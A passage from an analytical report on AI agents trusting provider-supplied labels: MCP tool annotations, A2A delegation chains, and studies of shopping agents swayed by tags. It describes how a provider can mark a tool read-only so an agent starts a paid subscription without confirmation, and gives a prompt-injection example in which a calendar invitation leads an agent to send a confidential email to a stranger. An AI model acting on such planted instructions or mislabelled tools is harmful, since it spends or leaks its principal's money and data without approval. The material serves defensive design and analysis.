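| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | True | Check the results for untrusted content |

The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that are not read-only. Every hint defaults to its cautious value, so an application that follows the specification treats a tool without annotations as one that might delete data or contact outsiders.

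### How a label can remove a confirmation

Applications use annotations mainly to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, presents the decision as a flow chart:

1. If the provider marks the tool as read-only, the call is low risk. Codex may approve it automatically, depending on the user's settings.
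2. If the tool is not read-only and may be destructive, Codex always asks.
3. If it is neither read-only nor destructive but is open-world, Codex also asks.
4. Any other call follows the user's ordinary approval settings.

Because the read-only test comes first, a tool that passes it never reaches the other tests. A web search that its provider marks as read-only and open-world counts as low risk, even though it sends the search terms to another company and may bring back a page with hidden instructions.

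Suppose the office lets its purchasing agent run read-only tools freely and wants to confirm everything else. The supplier's server offers two tools, `search_catalogue` and `start_trial`. The second begins a free month of the software subscription, which then renews at $900 a year. Let x be a call to a tool and r(x) the value of its read-only hint. The calls that the agent can make without a confirmation are

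E = {x : r(x) = true}

With honest labels, E contains only catalogue searches. If the supplier sets the hint to true for `start_trial`, the agent can start the trial without anyone at the office knowing, even though the office has not changed its settings. The tool provider only has to edit one value on its own server, whereas a merchant that wants a different merchant category code has to involve its bank.

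The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. To do this, an application has to tell which operations are sensitive, and the easiest way is to use the provider's hint.

In ChatGPT and Codex, the hints can affect whether the user has to approve a tool call at all, though OpenAI plays this down. It states in its *Reference* page for developers that the hints "only influence how ChatGPT or Codex frames the tool call" to the user, but on the same page it describes the destructive hint as a signal to get the user's explicit approval first.

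### The dispute over untrusted hints

When the project reviewed the original proposal for annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if applications could trust it, but he wondered what they could do with an untrusted flag. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that applications should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title.

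As a compromise, the project's specification calls all annotations hints and requires applications to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each application sets how much weight to give them, based on the information it has about the server.

Hosmer's rule would not reduce safety, because an application that ignores the hints falls back on the cautious defaults. The application would lose only the provider's reassurances, since a warning from an untrusted server, such as a destructive hint set to true, matches what the application already assumes.

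The compromise depends heavily on which servers count as trusted. The March 2026 post acknowledges that most applications trust any server the user has installed. If the office installed the supplier's server just to search its catalogue, it would also have accepted the supplier's word on which tools need confirmation.

The project now judges proposals for new annotations by whether they call for a hint, which informs a decision, or a contract, which enforces one. It argues that if an annotation is valuable only when it is true, its supporters want a contract and should look for one in the authorisation system, the connection to the server or the software that runs the tool.

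`readOnlyHint` does badly on this test. Skipping a confirmation makes sense only if the hint is true, as the post itself accepts, so an application that skips one needs a contract but has only a hint. Other uses can tolerate an occasional error. *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, a blog post by the developer gyorgy, gives the examples of showing destructive tools in a different colour and listing safer tools first.

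Several proposals would extend the annotations. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, first adopted in April 2026, set up a group to discuss them, led by people from GitHub and OpenAI. The group can make recommendations but cannot change the specification. Two of the drafts on its agenda would affect how servers label risk:

- *Tool Resolution* is for tools that do several things. A `manage_files` tool that can read or delete files has to carry the label for deleting, even when the agent only wants to read. Under the proposal, the application would tell the server what it planned to do, and the server would return annotations for that particular call.
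- *Trust and Sensitivity Annotations* would label the data that a tool returns, for example as private. An application could then stop the agent from passing private data to an open-world tool.

As gyorgy points out, the server would supply the labels in both cases. An honest provider could label calls more precisely, but a dishonest one could lie about a single call as easily as about a tool. Tool Resolution would also let the server see the details of a call before labelling it, so a dishonest provider could label small orders correctly and mislabel a large one.

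Neither proposal had become part of the protocol by late 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nothing about tool annotations among the July revisions. In late November, the project's index showed no accepted or final proposal on annotations.

### How OpenAI reviews annotations

OpenAI runs a public directory of plugins for ChatGPT and Codex, and it checks the annotations of any plugin that uses an MCP server before listing it. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* describe the process:

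1. The developer verifies their identity and gives OpenAI the server's address.
2. OpenAI scans the server and records each tool's description, schemas and annotations.
3. The developer justifies the annotations in writing. If the server reports that a tool is not read-only, calling it "functionally read-only" in the justification changes nothing.
4. The developer supplies test cases, and a demo account if the server needs a login. OpenAI may run automated scans or review the plugin manually.
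5. If OpenAI approves the plugin, the developer can publish it.

Developers must set the read-only, destructive and open-world hints for every tool, so they cannot omit them and leave the application to make the most cautious assumptions. OpenAI's *Plugins* documentation describes incorrect or missing hints as a common cause of rejection.

Some developers have struggled to work out from these rejections what they needed to fix. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes a notice that one or more annotations did not appear to match the tool's behaviour. The notice required an explicit true or false on every tool, and the developer asked whether this included the idempotent hint, which OpenAI's documentation lists as optional. In *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a developer who had received the same notice twice could not tell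 which tool was at fault. In *MCP submission blocked*, a third developer reported that the form kept requiring the three hints even though the server already supplied them. None of the threads establishes whether the labels were wrong.

OpenAI continues to check tools after publication. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez asked why a changed tool description had not appeared in ChatGPT and was told that every such change needed a new submission and review. OpenAI has since begun fetching tool definitions from each server periodically. If a provider changes a tool's annotations, the old definition stays in use until the new one passes automated checks.

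These checks compare definitions, and OpenAI does not keep a copy of the server's code. A tool could therefore be read-only during the review and start changing data the next day under the same annotation. Developers who change only the server do not have to resubmit the plugin if the change preserves what they have published, and they are the first to judge whether it does. AP2 has a similar gap, since a shop can change a product and keep the same stock number. OpenAI may investigate if users complain, and it can remove the plugin.

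### Sessions, baskets and checkout links

An honest developer and a careful reviewer can disagree about whether a tool is read-only, because definitions differ. *Class ToolAnnotations*, the Model Context Protocol's documentation for C# programmers, defines a read-only tool as one that has no side effects beyond using computing resources and creates no data in any system. OpenAI's review rules are just as strict, since they exclude any tool that can write logs. Most web servers log the requests they receive, so few remote tools would qualify under a literal reading.

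OpenAI's own definitions also conflict. Its *Reference* page defines a read-only tool as one that does not send data outside the conversation, but a few lines later it gives web search as an example of a read-only action, even though a web search has to send the search terms outside the conversation.

Until July 2026, a server could use a protocol-level session to keep track of what an agent had done, such as which items it had put in a shopping basket. The new specification removes these sessions and suggests that a shop instead offer a tool called `create_basket`, which returns an ID that the agent includes whenever it adds an item. Under the C# definition, `create_basket` is not read-only because the shop stores a new record. But an empty basket commits the user to nothing and may expire within a day, so asking them to confirm its creation would be a nuisance.

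A tool that returns a checkout link is harder to classify. It is read-only if it just combines the shop's web address with a product number, but not if the shop creates an order or reserves stock before returning the link. OpenAI requires most plugins to sell by sending the user to the merchant's own site. The developer could argue that the user is still safe because someone has to open the page and pay, unless the agent has a web browser and a payment card and could do both itself.

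"Destructive" also has more than one meaning. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, so a provider could reasonably label an email tool as not destructive, since sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing. OpenAI's reviewers label anything irreversible as destructive, including messages the sender cannot take back. If an application takes "not destructive" to mean "reversible", it may let an agent send emails without a warning, even though the provider labelled the tool correctly under MCP's definition. In the earlier notation, the call is in T(c) but outside P(c).

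A stricter definition of "read-only" would not fully solve the problem, because the hint only covers whether a tool changes data, and the principal cares about the consequences of using it. Adding a log entry and starting a subscription that renews at $900 a year both change data, but their consequences are very different. A tool that opens the payroll file can be read-only even under a strict definition and still do something the office manager would want to approve.

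### How often descriptions and code disagree

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University (2026), examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and found that 9.93% had descriptions inconsistent with their code. The study covered descriptions rather than annotations, so this figure does not measure how often read-only hints are false.

They represent a tool as a pair (D, C), where D is everything the model can read about it (the name, input schema and description) and C is the code. Let Φ stand for what the tool does and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, each in a claimed and an actual version. A tool is inconsistent if

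Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim

where ⊄ means "is not contained in". The second condition works in only one direction: a tool may have fewer effects than it discloses, but not more. A read-only hint amounts to a claim that the tool makes no changes at all, so a single change would make it false.

The researchers divide inconsistencies into seven types, the first four about function and the last three about side effects. Their examples are variations on a file-search tool.

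| Type | What the description promises | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Searches local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Searches local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | Searches local files by name | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous function | "Processes" local files | Searches local files |
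| Resource overconsumption | Searches local files by name | Indexes the whole disk first |
| State mutation | Searches local files by name | Also changes the folder's permissions |
| Data leakage | Searches local files by name | Also uploads the search terms |

To find such cases, Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker, a program that analyses tools without running them. It collects a tool's description, the function that runs first, the project's own functions called from there (up to three levels deep), and sensitive operations such as network requests and file deletions. It then gives the description and code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in two separate prompts, one asking whether they are consistent and the other whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third prompt asks the model to weigh the two explanations and decide.

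The researchers tested the program on 400 real tools, half of which it had flagged as inconsistent. Two of them checked each tool independently, and a third settled any disagreements. The wording of the question made a large difference. The prompt about consistency found only 47% of the inconsistent tools, while the prompt about inconsistency found all of them, but 21% of its flags were wrong. The full procedure found 97%, and 4% of its flags were wrong.

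In the main study, 2,170 of the 19,200 tools had no description, which left 17,030 to check. The program flagged 1,907, or 9.93% of all tools and 11.20% of those with descriptions. The flagged tools were spread across 775 servers, 35% of the total. The most common fault, in 35.4% of cases, was overclaiming, which would often just make the agent fail at its task.

Undeclared side effects are closer to false read-only labels. They made up 24.8% of the cases, or about 2.8% of the tools with descriptions. The true share is probably higher, because Shi and colleagues counted each tool only under its main fault. For example, they describe two tools with undeclared side effects primarily as overclaiming. One was described as asking for the user's approval before submitting an order to an exchange, but its code submitted the order immediately. The other was described as running database queries "safely"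 on a table of salaries, but it would execute any command and save the changes.

The program probably missed more than the 97% figure suggests, because half the tools in the test were ones it had flagged, compared with 11% in the main study. Of the 200 tools in the test that it had passed, the researchers found five (2.5%) to be inconsistent. At that rate, it would have missed about 378 of the 15,123 tools it passed in the main study. Adding these to the tools it flagged, minus false alarms, gives about 2,200 inconsistent tools, or 13% of those with descriptions. The program would have found about 83% of them. This estimate is rough because it depends on just five missed cases.

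The study covered only servers written in Python, which account for nearly 40% of working MCP servers. It counted every tool equally, so it does not show how often agents encounter a misleading description. It also does not establish whether developers intended to mislead. Shi and colleagues note that many cases could result from neglect, such as a developer changing the code without updating the description.

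Annotations might be more accurate than descriptions, because a true-or-false value is easier to get right than a paragraph, but they might be less accurate if developers copy them from one tool to the next. On servers with several inconsistent tools, 66% of those tools shared the server's most common type of fault. The researchers suggest this may come from shared habits and templates. A wrong annotation in a template could spread the same way.

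### Remedies and their costs

MCP's cautious defaults protect users from providers that declare nothing, but not from those that make false declarations. They also give providers a reason to declare their tools harmless, because a tool without annotations may trigger a confirmation each time an agent uses it. Many servers have no annotations, and applications vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. Even the MCP project's own example server had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when the project accepted *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026), which covered the rest. An application that followed the defaults would have treated the other 17 as potentially destructive, whether or not they were harmless.

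Providers can reduce unnecessary confirmations by splitting a tool such as `manage_files` into separate tools for reading and deleting, as gyorgy recommends. Each tool can then have an accurate label, though the agent has more tools to choose from.

Another approach is to believe hints only from certain servers, such as those a company's own staff run. The Fudan results give this some support, because 183 servers, about 8% of the total, accounted for 60% of the inconsistencies. But the remaining 757 cases were spread over 592 servers with only one or two each, so a server with mostly accurate descriptions could still have a misleading one. The risk also grows with each server a user adds. If 35% of servers have at least one inconsistent tool, the chance that at least one of five servers picked at random has such a tool is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%. The actual chance may differ, because users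 do not pick at random and popular servers may be better maintained.

The application also has to know which server it is dealing with. MCP's specification warns that the names servers give themselves may not be unique, so a list of trusted servers needs a more reliable identifier, such as each server's web address.

A platform review like OpenAI's spares users from judging every server themselves, but it delays honest developers. Shi and colleagues suggest that marketplaces require evidence that a tool's description matches its code, at least for tools that could do serious harm. However, a company that runs its server remotely might refuse to hand over the code.

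*Sandboxing* limits what a program can do regardless of its label. If a tool labelled read-only tries to write outside the folder it has access to, the sandbox blocks it. Many developers of autonomous agents prefer sandboxing to confirmations, which they think slow the work down. But a sandbox on the office's computer can't control the changes `start_trial` makes to records on the supplier's computers.

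For remote tools, a limited login can sometimes serve the same purpose. In the salaries example, a read-only database account would have blocked any changes, however the tool was described. Someone has to set up such an account for each service, and the agent needs a different one when it has a legitimate reason to write. A limited login would not help with `start_trial` unless the supplier offered one that could search but not buy, and even then the supplier would be enforcing the limit.

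An application could also ignore the hints and classify the tools itself. If it used only the descriptions, it would still be relying on what the provider says. If it had the code, it could use a method like DCIChecker's, which would take two or three model calls per tool each time the code changed. Existing security scanners are not a ready substitute. gyorgy mentions one, Snyk's Agent Scan, as a way to verify what tools do, but it flagged only 50 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the Fudan test. Agent Scan is meant to find security risks in general, so the test did not measure how well it does that.

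Tools can be dangerous in combination even when each one is labelled correctly. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders. An instruction planted in a calendar invitation could lead such an agent to look up a confidential email and send it to a stranger. An application can guard against this by requiring approval for any outgoing message once the agent has read untrusted content, but to do so it has to know which tools read private data and which can send it out. A company could work this out by hand for the twenty tools its agents use every day, but could hardly do so for every server its employees might install.

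## Categories passed along chains of agents

An agent that cannot do part of a task can hand that part to another agent, along with some of its authority. Most designs for this follow a rule called *attenuation*, which says that an agent may pass on no more authority than it holds. Software can enforce the rule when the authority is a list of labels, such as "standard room". The rule protects the principal much less when each agent in the chain defines those labels in its own way.

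### A hotel booking in four steps

Suppose the office tells its agent to book "routine travel" for no more than $250 a night. The manager means plain, refundable rooms near a customer. An employee needs a room for two nights, so the office's agent passes the job to a travel company's booking agent, which requests a "standard" room from a hotel group's agent.

| Who receives the request | Permission as written | What the recipient takes it to cover |
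|---|---|---|
| Office's agent | Routine travel, up to $250 a night | Any domestic trip to see a customer |
| Booking agent | Hotel for routine travel, two nights, up to $250 a night | A room in its "standard" class, refundable or not |
| Hotel group's agent | Standard room, two nights, up to $250 a night | The cheapest type of room at any of its hotels in the area |
| Golf resort in the group | Cheapest room type, two nights, up to $250 a night | A prepaid room overlooking the course, at $240 |

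The written permission only narrowed, from travel to hotels to one type of room, and the price stayed under the limit. But the booking agent's "standard" class took no account of refunds, and the hotel group used "standard" for a rank within each hotel, so even the lowest-ranked room at a golf resort is a holiday room. Each label was correct by the definition of the party that used it.

### How agents describe their own skills

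AP2 does not cover delegation between agents. Agents from different companies can find and instruct each other through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, each agent publishes an *agent card*, a file that lists its address, login requirements and skills.

Each skill on an agent's card has an ID, a name, a description and keywords, and can include sample requests. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for developers, calls the card a "self-describing manifest" and a skill "largely a descriptive concept". In a sample card from the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, the only skill has the description "Say hi."

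The hotel group could therefore publish a skill called "Standard room booking" with the keyword "business travel", and the protocol would define neither phrase. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that matching a task to an agent still requires a language model or the developer's own routing table.

Three checks can take place when the booking agent contacts the hotel group's agent:

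1. The booking agent should check the server's security certificate, which shows that it has reached the right web address.
2. If the card has a signature, the booking agent can confirm that the card came from the claimed provider and that nobody has altered it.
3. The hotel group's server must authenticate the booking agent. It then applies its own rules about what that agent may do.

None of these checks tests whether a skill matches its description. Signatures are also optional. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to install the signing software separately, according to its *card signing* page. Ghumare points out that even when a signature is valid, the client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, add that a signed card does not limit the authority one agent passes to another.

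Few organisations publish cards. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found them at 65 of the 22,341 organisations in its catalogue, and software that follows the specification could read only ten of the cards. No registry or automatic validator had warned the other 55 organisations about their mistakes. A survey of public addresses would miss cards that companies use internally, so it may understate how many agents use the protocol.

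A2A lets an agent pass a question back up the chain. An agent that needs approval changes the task's status to "authorisation required" and explains what it needs. The hotel group's agent could ask the booking agent, which could ask the office's agent, which could ask the manager. This gives the chain a "confirm first" option, but only if the agent doing the work recognises that it needs approval. If the hotel group's agent classifies the golf-view room as standard, it has no reason to ask for approval.

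### How credentials enforce attenuation

Let A₁ be the set of labels that the office's agent may use, A₂ the set that it passes to the booking agent, and so on down the chain. Attenuation requires that

A₄ ⊆ A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁

This guarantees that the set of permitted labels cannot grow. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves the general version by induction, showing that if no single step can add a permission, no sequence of steps can.

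A record of who delegated to whom does not ensure that permissions shrink along the chain. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one application access to another, can record a chain of delegations but does not compute a smaller permission at each step. Several newer designs build this reduction into the credential.

*CAPMAS* (2026) uses macaroons, tokens that any holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer. The booking agent could add "standard rooms only" to its token before passing it on, and the token's cryptography would stop the next agent from removing that restriction.

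In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent signs the permission it passes on. To verify a chain, the system starts with the last credential and works back to the first. At each step it checks the signature, confirms that nobody has revoked the credential, and compares the permission with a copy of the delegating agent's limits from the time of delegation. Other rules set which types of agent may delegate to which, and how long a chain may be.

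These checks limit the damage when an agent goes wrong. If hidden instructions on a web page took over the booking agent, the agent still could not turn a token for standard rooms into one for flights or suites.

Limits on individual agents do not protect a shared total. Suppose the office's agent has $500 for a trip and gives two booking agents a limit of $500 each. Together they can spend $1,000 without either exceeding its limit. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that tokens in the Agent Identity Protocol, another credential design, carry a spending ceiling but no running balance. Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared record in which each agent reserves part of the total before buying anything.

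### Fewer labels, more rooms

Suppose the office's agent may book rooms labelled "standard" or "superior", but gives the booking agent a credential for "standard" rooms only. The hotel group then simplifies its room types.

| Room | Price | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain double | $140 | Standard | Standard |
| Plain twin | $150 | Standard | Standard |
| Larger double | $190 | Superior | Standard |
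| Golf-view room, non-refundable | $240 | Resort | Standard |
| Suite | $400 | Suite | Suite |

The office's agent could book three of these rooms under the old labels, and the booking agent could book two. Under the new labels, the booking agent can book four, including the golf-view room, which neither agent could book when the office set the mandate. The booking agent's credential still lists one label, and all the signatures are still valid.

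Let lₖ(x) be the label on item x when agent k uses its credential. The agent's effective scope is then

Eₖ = {x : lₖ(x) ∈ Aₖ}

If every agent relies on the same fixed labels, Aₖ ⊆ A₁ implies Eₖ ⊆ E₁, so attenuation limits actions as well as labels. If the labels change after the delegation, or two parties label the same room differently, Eₖ can contain actions that E₁ did not, even when Aₖ is smaller than A₁. Copying the earlier limits, as *AGENTCAP* does, would not prevent this if the limit were the word "standard", because the copy would include the word but not the hotel group's room list.

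A price limit is more reliable, since a $250 limit excludes the suite whatever its label. But the limit still depends on how price is defined. If it covers only the nightly rate and the resort adds a daily fee of $45, the golf-view room costs $285.

### What the 2026 frameworks guarantee

*InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a protocol that narrows a permission by intersecting two sets and verifying a signature. This is simple and needs no separate policy language. Suppose one agent may book {standard, superior} and the next handles {standard, suite}. The intersection is {standard}, whether or not the two companies use that word for the same rooms. If the second company called its plain rooms "classic", the intersection would be empty and the office would lose rooms that the manager wanted.

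*CAPMAS* addresses the earlier step of choosing the restrictions to put in the token, which it treats as a search for the privileges that best fit the user's request. The paper acknowledges that no finite list of privileges can capture every request in ordinary language without losing something. For "routine travel", the closest privilege might be "book hotels". The token would then prevent later agents from exceeding that privilege, but the privilege itself would already be too broad.

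Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that narrowing a scope, or attenuation, requires an ordering, a rule that determines which of two scopes is narrower. They concede that "a general semantic ordering for attenuation remains domain-specific". Files have a natural ordering, because a document sits in a folder, which sits in a workspace. Hotel rooms have no comparable structure, so somebody has to decide whether "standard" at a resort is narrower than "business class" in a city.

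Their own framework stores users, agents and resources in a graph. An agent can open a document only if all of the following hold:

- a person who has access to the document started the chain of delegation;
- every delegation in the chain is still valid;
- the agent has an active session in the document's scope, such as the engineering department.

In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent can read a design document in an engineering folder that Bob can view. Ibrahim and Li prove that the system grants an agent access only if all three conditions hold. But the proof takes the links between folders and scopes as given. If an administrator attached a payroll folder to the engineering scope by mistake, and Bob had access to that folder, the agent could read it without any new delegation. Bob's own access at least limits what the agent can read, but the hotel booking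 has no similar limit because the manager could buy any room.

The experiments in *Overlaying Governance* measured the speed of access checks. Ibrahim and Li generated artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack and ran 1,000 operations in each of 13 scenarios, the largest with about 786,000 relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds in every scenario. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents, because a few checks were slow. The results suggest that the checks are fast enough for companies to run on every action. They do not show whether the scopes would mean what the person delegating intended.

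Wei and Xiong try to avoid the problem by defining authority as a set of effects (such as "spend up to $250 on a refundable room") instead of labels. When an agent delegates, it can only remove effects or add conditions. By their theorem, no chain of delegations can then permit an effect outside the original grant.

This is a stronger guarantee than A₄ ⊆ A₁ because it limits what agents can do, but it also requires more. Each credential must carry the full conditions, not just a scope's name, and whoever checks it must be able to evaluate them. Each tool also needs an *effect contract*, a certified description that covers everything a call to the tool could do. If the contract for the hotel's booking tool wrongly described all standard rooms as refundable, the check would approve the golf-view room. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that a wrong contract breaks the guarantee silently.

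The model assumes that attackers do not control the people who sign these contracts. For an outside service, the signers would have to rely partly on the provider's own description, along with program analysis and observations of the service's behaviour. The cancellation terms in a contract for a hotel room, for example, would probably come from the hotel.

Another of their theorems concerns permissions that can lose a condition in translation from one system to another. If the second system cannot express the condition, it allows more than the principal intended. For example, the condition "refundable" disappears if the hotel group's software has no field for it. Zhou and Zhang's comparison of the controls with the approved policy would detect the loss if the booking were described correctly.

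Wei and Xiong prove these results but do not measure a working system. They cite a test of a related design, cA2A, which adds narrowing credentials to A2A. Its developers checked 5,400 computer-generated chains and reported that verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per step. Their system also rejected credentials that an attacker had reused or spliced in from another chain. Wei and Xiong conclude that the cryptography already exists but that agents lack a shared vocabulary for the authority they pass on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* similarly finds that early proposals agree that authority should narrow at each step, but that there is no settled way to describe a task's scope to both machines and users.

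### Crosswalks and compounding errors

Agents without a shared vocabulary need a *crosswalk*, a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. Ibrahim and Li made a small one by hand to cover GitHub and Google Drive. They classed GitHub teams as groups, and both GitHub code repositories and Drive folders as "containers". A rule for all containers would therefore treat a repository like a folder of documents, although changing code can have very different consequences from editing a memo.

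A category in one system often corresponds to several in another. The booking agent's "standard" might match the hotel group's "classic", "comfort" and "resort classic", and a crosswalk that matched it to all three would include the golf-view room. Sometimes the closest match is broader than the original, as when "refundable standard room" becomes "standard room" because the hotel group does not classify rooms by refund terms. SAP Ariba's lookup makes this kind of match when it falls back from eight digits of a commodity code to two. A crosswalk can also go out of date. If the hotel group changed its room types in May, a booking agent with April's table would apply the old meanings to the new labels.

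A crosswalk that is safe for a list of permitted categories can be unsafe for a list of forbidden ones. Suppose it maps "alcohol" to "wine". If the office permits alcohol, the mapping only blocks some purchases that the office would have accepted. If the office forbids alcohol, the mapping lets the agent buy whisky. To be safe for permissions, a mapping must choose a new category that contains nothing outside the old one. To be safe for bans, it must choose new categories that together include everything in the old one.

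The hotel booking involved four mappings: from the manager's words to the office's category, from that category to the booking agent's class, from the class to the hotel group's room type, and from the type to an actual room. Suppose each mapping is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent. The chance that all four are right is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

About 185 of every 1,000 bookings would then involve at least one wrong mapping. For the whole chain to be right 95% of the time, each mapping would have to be right about 98.7% of the time.

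The errors might not be independent. Two companies could use the same language model or copy the same faulty table, so their mistakes would tend to affect the same bookings. If all four mappings always failed together, 95% of bookings would have no errors. If no two ever failed on the same booking, 20% of bookings would have one error and 80% would have none. The true figure must lie between 80% and 95%, so assuming independence gives a result close to the worst case.

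An average can also hide how the errors are distributed. A single wrong row in a crosswalk affects every booking that uses it, so an office that always sends its staff to the same resort could get the wrong room every time, while another office never has a problem.

Some wrong mappings only cause the agent to refuse a suitable room, and a later error occasionally cancels out an earlier one. The share of bookings with overreach would therefore be lower than the 19% with a faulty mapping.

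### Sending the definition with the label

The office could reduce these errors by sending its original definition along with the label and requiring each labeller to identify itself and supply its own definition. Its agent would then compare the room with what the manager asked for, much as a buyer can prevent drift by comparing each substitute with the original product. For the hotel booking, the record might contain:

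| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Office's requirement | Private room near the customer, refundable until the day before, at most $250 a night including fees |
| Label | Standard room |
| Labeller | Hotel group |
| Labeller's definition | Cheapest type of room at each hotel |
| Version | Room list of May 2026, valid until the end of August |

Under the two definitions, "standard" does not guarantee a refund or a location near the customer. The office's agent could ask the hotel group for the missing facts or ask the manager whether to go ahead.

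*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar records for payments. Each fact, such as the result of a sanctions check, carries its source, the source's version, an expiry date and a privacy class. The system never merges these facts into a single "compliant" label. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, whose system the paper describes.

An office also needs to verify the labeller's identity. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the foundation that manages a global system of company identifiers, proposes credentials that prove an agent's identity, its delegated authority and its links to an organisation. These would help the office trace a wrong label to the hotel group. GLEIF expects many agents to work briefly on small sub-tasks, so the responsible parties may need to issue and revoke credentials "on the fly", which would be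 difficult if an outside body had to approve each one.

Fuller definitions also reveal more about the principal. The office's definition might disclose which customer the employee is visiting, and the hotel group can see from the $250 limit how much it can charge. A draft submitted to the IETF warns that A2A cards expose all of an agent's capabilities at once and can let others track it across contexts. It proposes a format that lets an agent reveal only selected parts of its card. The office could likewise disclose its refund rule and hide its price limit. But the hotel group cannot check a condition it cannot see, so the office's own agent would have to check the price before paying.

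Compatibility is a more immediate obstacle. The A2A specification recommends that software ignore fields it does not recognise, so that old and new versions can work together. An older booking agent could therefore read "standard", skip the definition and carry on. AP2 treats an unfamiliar constraint as unmet, which is safer.

A2A also supports extensions, which an agent can list in its card and mark as required. Other agents must then support the extension to deal with that agent. A hotel group could use this to insist on full definitions from its clients. But the office's agent is a client, so it would have to check each hotel group's card for the extension and refuse to book where it was missing. With so few readable cards in public use, it would have little choice of hotels.

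## Experiments on whether AI agents accept supplied labels

Several researchers have tested how shopping agents react to labels by changing a product's label, but not the product itself, and counting how often agents then choose it. Most of these experiments let the agent buy anything on offer, so they measure choice among permitted products. Others limit what the agent may buy and measure whether it respects the limit. Experiments without a limit give only indirect evidence about whether agents would respect one, because an agent might favour products with flattering labels and still refuse anything it isn't authorised to buy.

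There appears to be no published experiment that gives an agent a category limit and then moves a forbidden product into the permitted category.

### Tags in a simulated shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to measure how agents choose among permitted products. The shop shows eight products on one page, from Amazon listings in a category such as staplers, toothpaste or washing machines. The researchers tell the agent to pick something that would suit a typical person. The agent reads a screenshot of the page, explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart.

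For each of eight categories, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products' positions, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and assigned three kinds of tag at random:

- "Sponsored", on one to four listings;
- "Overall Pick", an endorsement from the shop, on a listing that was not sponsored;
- "Only X Remaining", a stock warning, on a listing with neither of the other tags.

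Tags were assigned to products at random, so better products were no more likely to have them, and the researchers could attribute a change in the agent's choices to the tag itself.

They estimated the effects with a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for choices among several options. Each product j has a score Uⱼ, which adds up the effects of its position, tags, price, rating, reviews and other qualities. The probability that the agent chooses it is

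P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

If a tag adds β to the score of a product that the agent would otherwise choose with probability p, the new probability is

p′ = p·exp(β) / (1 − p + p·exp(β))

For Claude Sonnet 4, the Overall Pick tag had a β of 1.060, which multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by about 2.89. A 10% chance would therefore rise to 0.289 / (0.9 + 0.289), or 24.3%. The table shows the results of the same calculation for each tag and model.

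| Tag on a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall Pick | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Sponsored | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Only X Remaining | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

The stock warning had a statistically clear effect only on Gemini. All three models favoured sponsored products less, which Allouah and colleagues interpret as giving less weight to advertising. The models treated the shop's endorsement as a credible signal, although many shops earn a commission on what they sell.

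The endorsement could also cost the principal money. By the model's estimates, Claude would be as likely to choose a stapler with the tag at about $19 as the same stapler without it at $10. The equivalent prices with the tag are about $16 for GPT-4.1 and $24 for Gemini. The $19 and $24 figures are extrapolations, since nearly all the random price changes in the experiment were smaller. But they suggest that a label can greatly increase what a principal pays without the agent breaking any rule, such as a $25 cap on staplers.

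The tags had similar effects when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of product data. In that format a tag is a field set to true or false, much like a tool annotation.

The Overall Pick tag mattered far less when the researchers gave agents a more specific instruction to ignore position and prioritise price. For GPT-4.1, a 10% price cut raised the odds of selection by about 18% under the original instruction and 165% under the new one. Labels may therefore influence agents less when principals specify what to prioritise.

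For a later poster, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. As in the earlier work, a sponsored tag made agents less likely to choose a product, and the shop's endorsement made them more likely to. The poster's summary does not give the size of these effects, so it does not show whether newer models rely less on endorsements.

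### The same mouse pad under a new title

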